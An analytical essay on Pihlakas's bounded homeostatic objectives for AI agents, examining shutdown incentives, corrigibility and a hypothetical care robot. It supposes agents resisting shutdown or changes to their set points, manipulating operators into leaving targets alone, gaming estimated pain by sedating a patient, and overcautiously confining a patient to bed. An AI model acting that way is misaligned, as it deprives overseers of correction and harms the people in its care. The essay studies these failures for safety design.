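Pihlakas's formula can instead give an agent a reason to seek shutdown. Its rewards are never above zero, so if shutdown stops the penalties, an agent that expects to miss its targets would do better switched off. The obvious fix is to penalize being off, but that again gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown.

Pihlakas's main reply is that people can adjust the set points, and that the agent should expect them to. A standard for judging this comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. Its *Corrigibility in AI systems* calls agents corrigible if they have no incentives to manipulate, resist or deceive their operators. The standard can be applied to an agent whose variable is at its set point of 10, and whose operator wants to raise the set point to 20.

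- If the agent judges the future by its present target, moving to 20 will eventually cost it 10² = 100 at every step. It gains by blocking the change.
- If it judges each moment by the target in force at that moment, it has no reason to defend the old target for its own sake. But it will pay a penalty until it reaches 20, so it gains by persuading the operator to leave the target alone.

In the second case, the agent can close any gap either by moving the variable to the target or by getting the operator to move the target to the variable. Adjustable set points can therefore remove one motive for resisting changes while leaving a motive to manipulate the operator. Pihlakas wants agents neither to resist changes to their targets nor to induce them, and acknowledges that the details still need to be worked out and tested. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, formally define a property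 of this kind, called shutdown instructability. It is a version of corrigibility, which they describe as following a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. Adjustable set points alone do not prevent such influence. Carey and Everitt show that shutdown instructability implies that the agent shuts down appropriately, people keep their autonomy and users avoid harm.

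Discouraging long-term plans gives an agent less reason to prevent a future shutdown, but also less reason to avoid causing delayed harm. If each step counts half as much as the one before, a penalty of 100 that is ten steps away counts for only about 0.1, so the agent has almost no reason to avoid either one.

Pihlakas also proposes objectives such as being agreeable and not harming the operators, which would act as a partial off switch. This is a better reply because resisting would itself be penalized. But the penalty for resisting has to outweigh the penalties on other objectives. If resisting puts agreeableness 3 units off its target, the penalty is 9, and if giving way leaves the battery 5 units off, the penalty is 25. With equal weights the agent resists, so agreeableness would need almost three times the weight of the battery. The weight needed would change with the size of the battery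 deficit, and Pihlakas considers giving some objectives absolute priority instead.

In Keramati and Gutkin's formula, a large deficit in one variable reduces the reward for meeting every other need. Correcting a shortfall of 3 in agreeableness earns a reward of 3 when everything else is on target, but only √(40² + 3²) − 40, or about 0.11, when the agent is also 40 short of energy. An agent with a large energy deficit would therefore have almost no incentive to cooperate. Pihlakas's formula avoids this by adding a separate squared penalty for each variable, so the same correction always earns 9.

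### Whose condition the variables describe

Agreeableness and harm to operators differ from battery charge because they concern people. A robot that looks after an elderly patient could regulate its own charge, motor temperature and uncertainty, or it could regulate the patient's pain, thirst and risk of falling. If the patient falls while the battery is low, the first robot may leave to recharge, while the second has a reason to stay until help comes. The second robot also needs its battery, but only to help the patient. It has less reason to resist being switched off when someone else is ready to take over, though it might still resist if it predicted that the patient would be worse off.

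The second design is closer to safety because the deviations it corrects are themselves harms, or are likely to lead to harm. Many of these variables suit both an upper and a lower limit. Pihlakas and colleagues describe an agent that gains from overfeeding someone, or from trying to make them excessively happy, while the person suffers from the excess. A target for how much the person eats would penalise the overfeeding, but a target for the agent's own energy would not.

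But unlike the battery's charge, a variable such as the patient's pain is not purely internal to the robot, which contains only an estimate of it. Keramati and Gutkin describe what can happen when an estimate is wrong. In their theory, an animal judges food by its taste and smell, before digestion has had any effect. They use this to explain why animals seek out saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories, and why food injected into a vein is not rewarding even though it meets the same need as eating. Their proof that seeking reward keeps the body stable applies only if the estimates are right on average.

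A robot that regulates estimated pain could similarly lower the estimate without relieving the pain. It might give a sedative that stops the patient complaining, or stop asking how they feel. Its internal variable would then be at the set point while the patient still suffered. To prevent this, the designers need sensors and tests that recognise suffering in any form, which is as open-ended a task as listing harmful situations. Bounded goals only affect how the robot responds to harm it has already detected.

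The demand for certainty also returns when a robot tries to make the risk of a fall as low as possible, since it may then keep the patient in bed. Pihlakas would add human autonomy as another objective, so that confinement would count against the robot's goals, and would apply diminishing returns to safety as well. Someone must still decide how much risk is acceptable for a walk in the garden. The patient normally makes that choice and may choose differently tomorrow, so the robot would have to keep asking.
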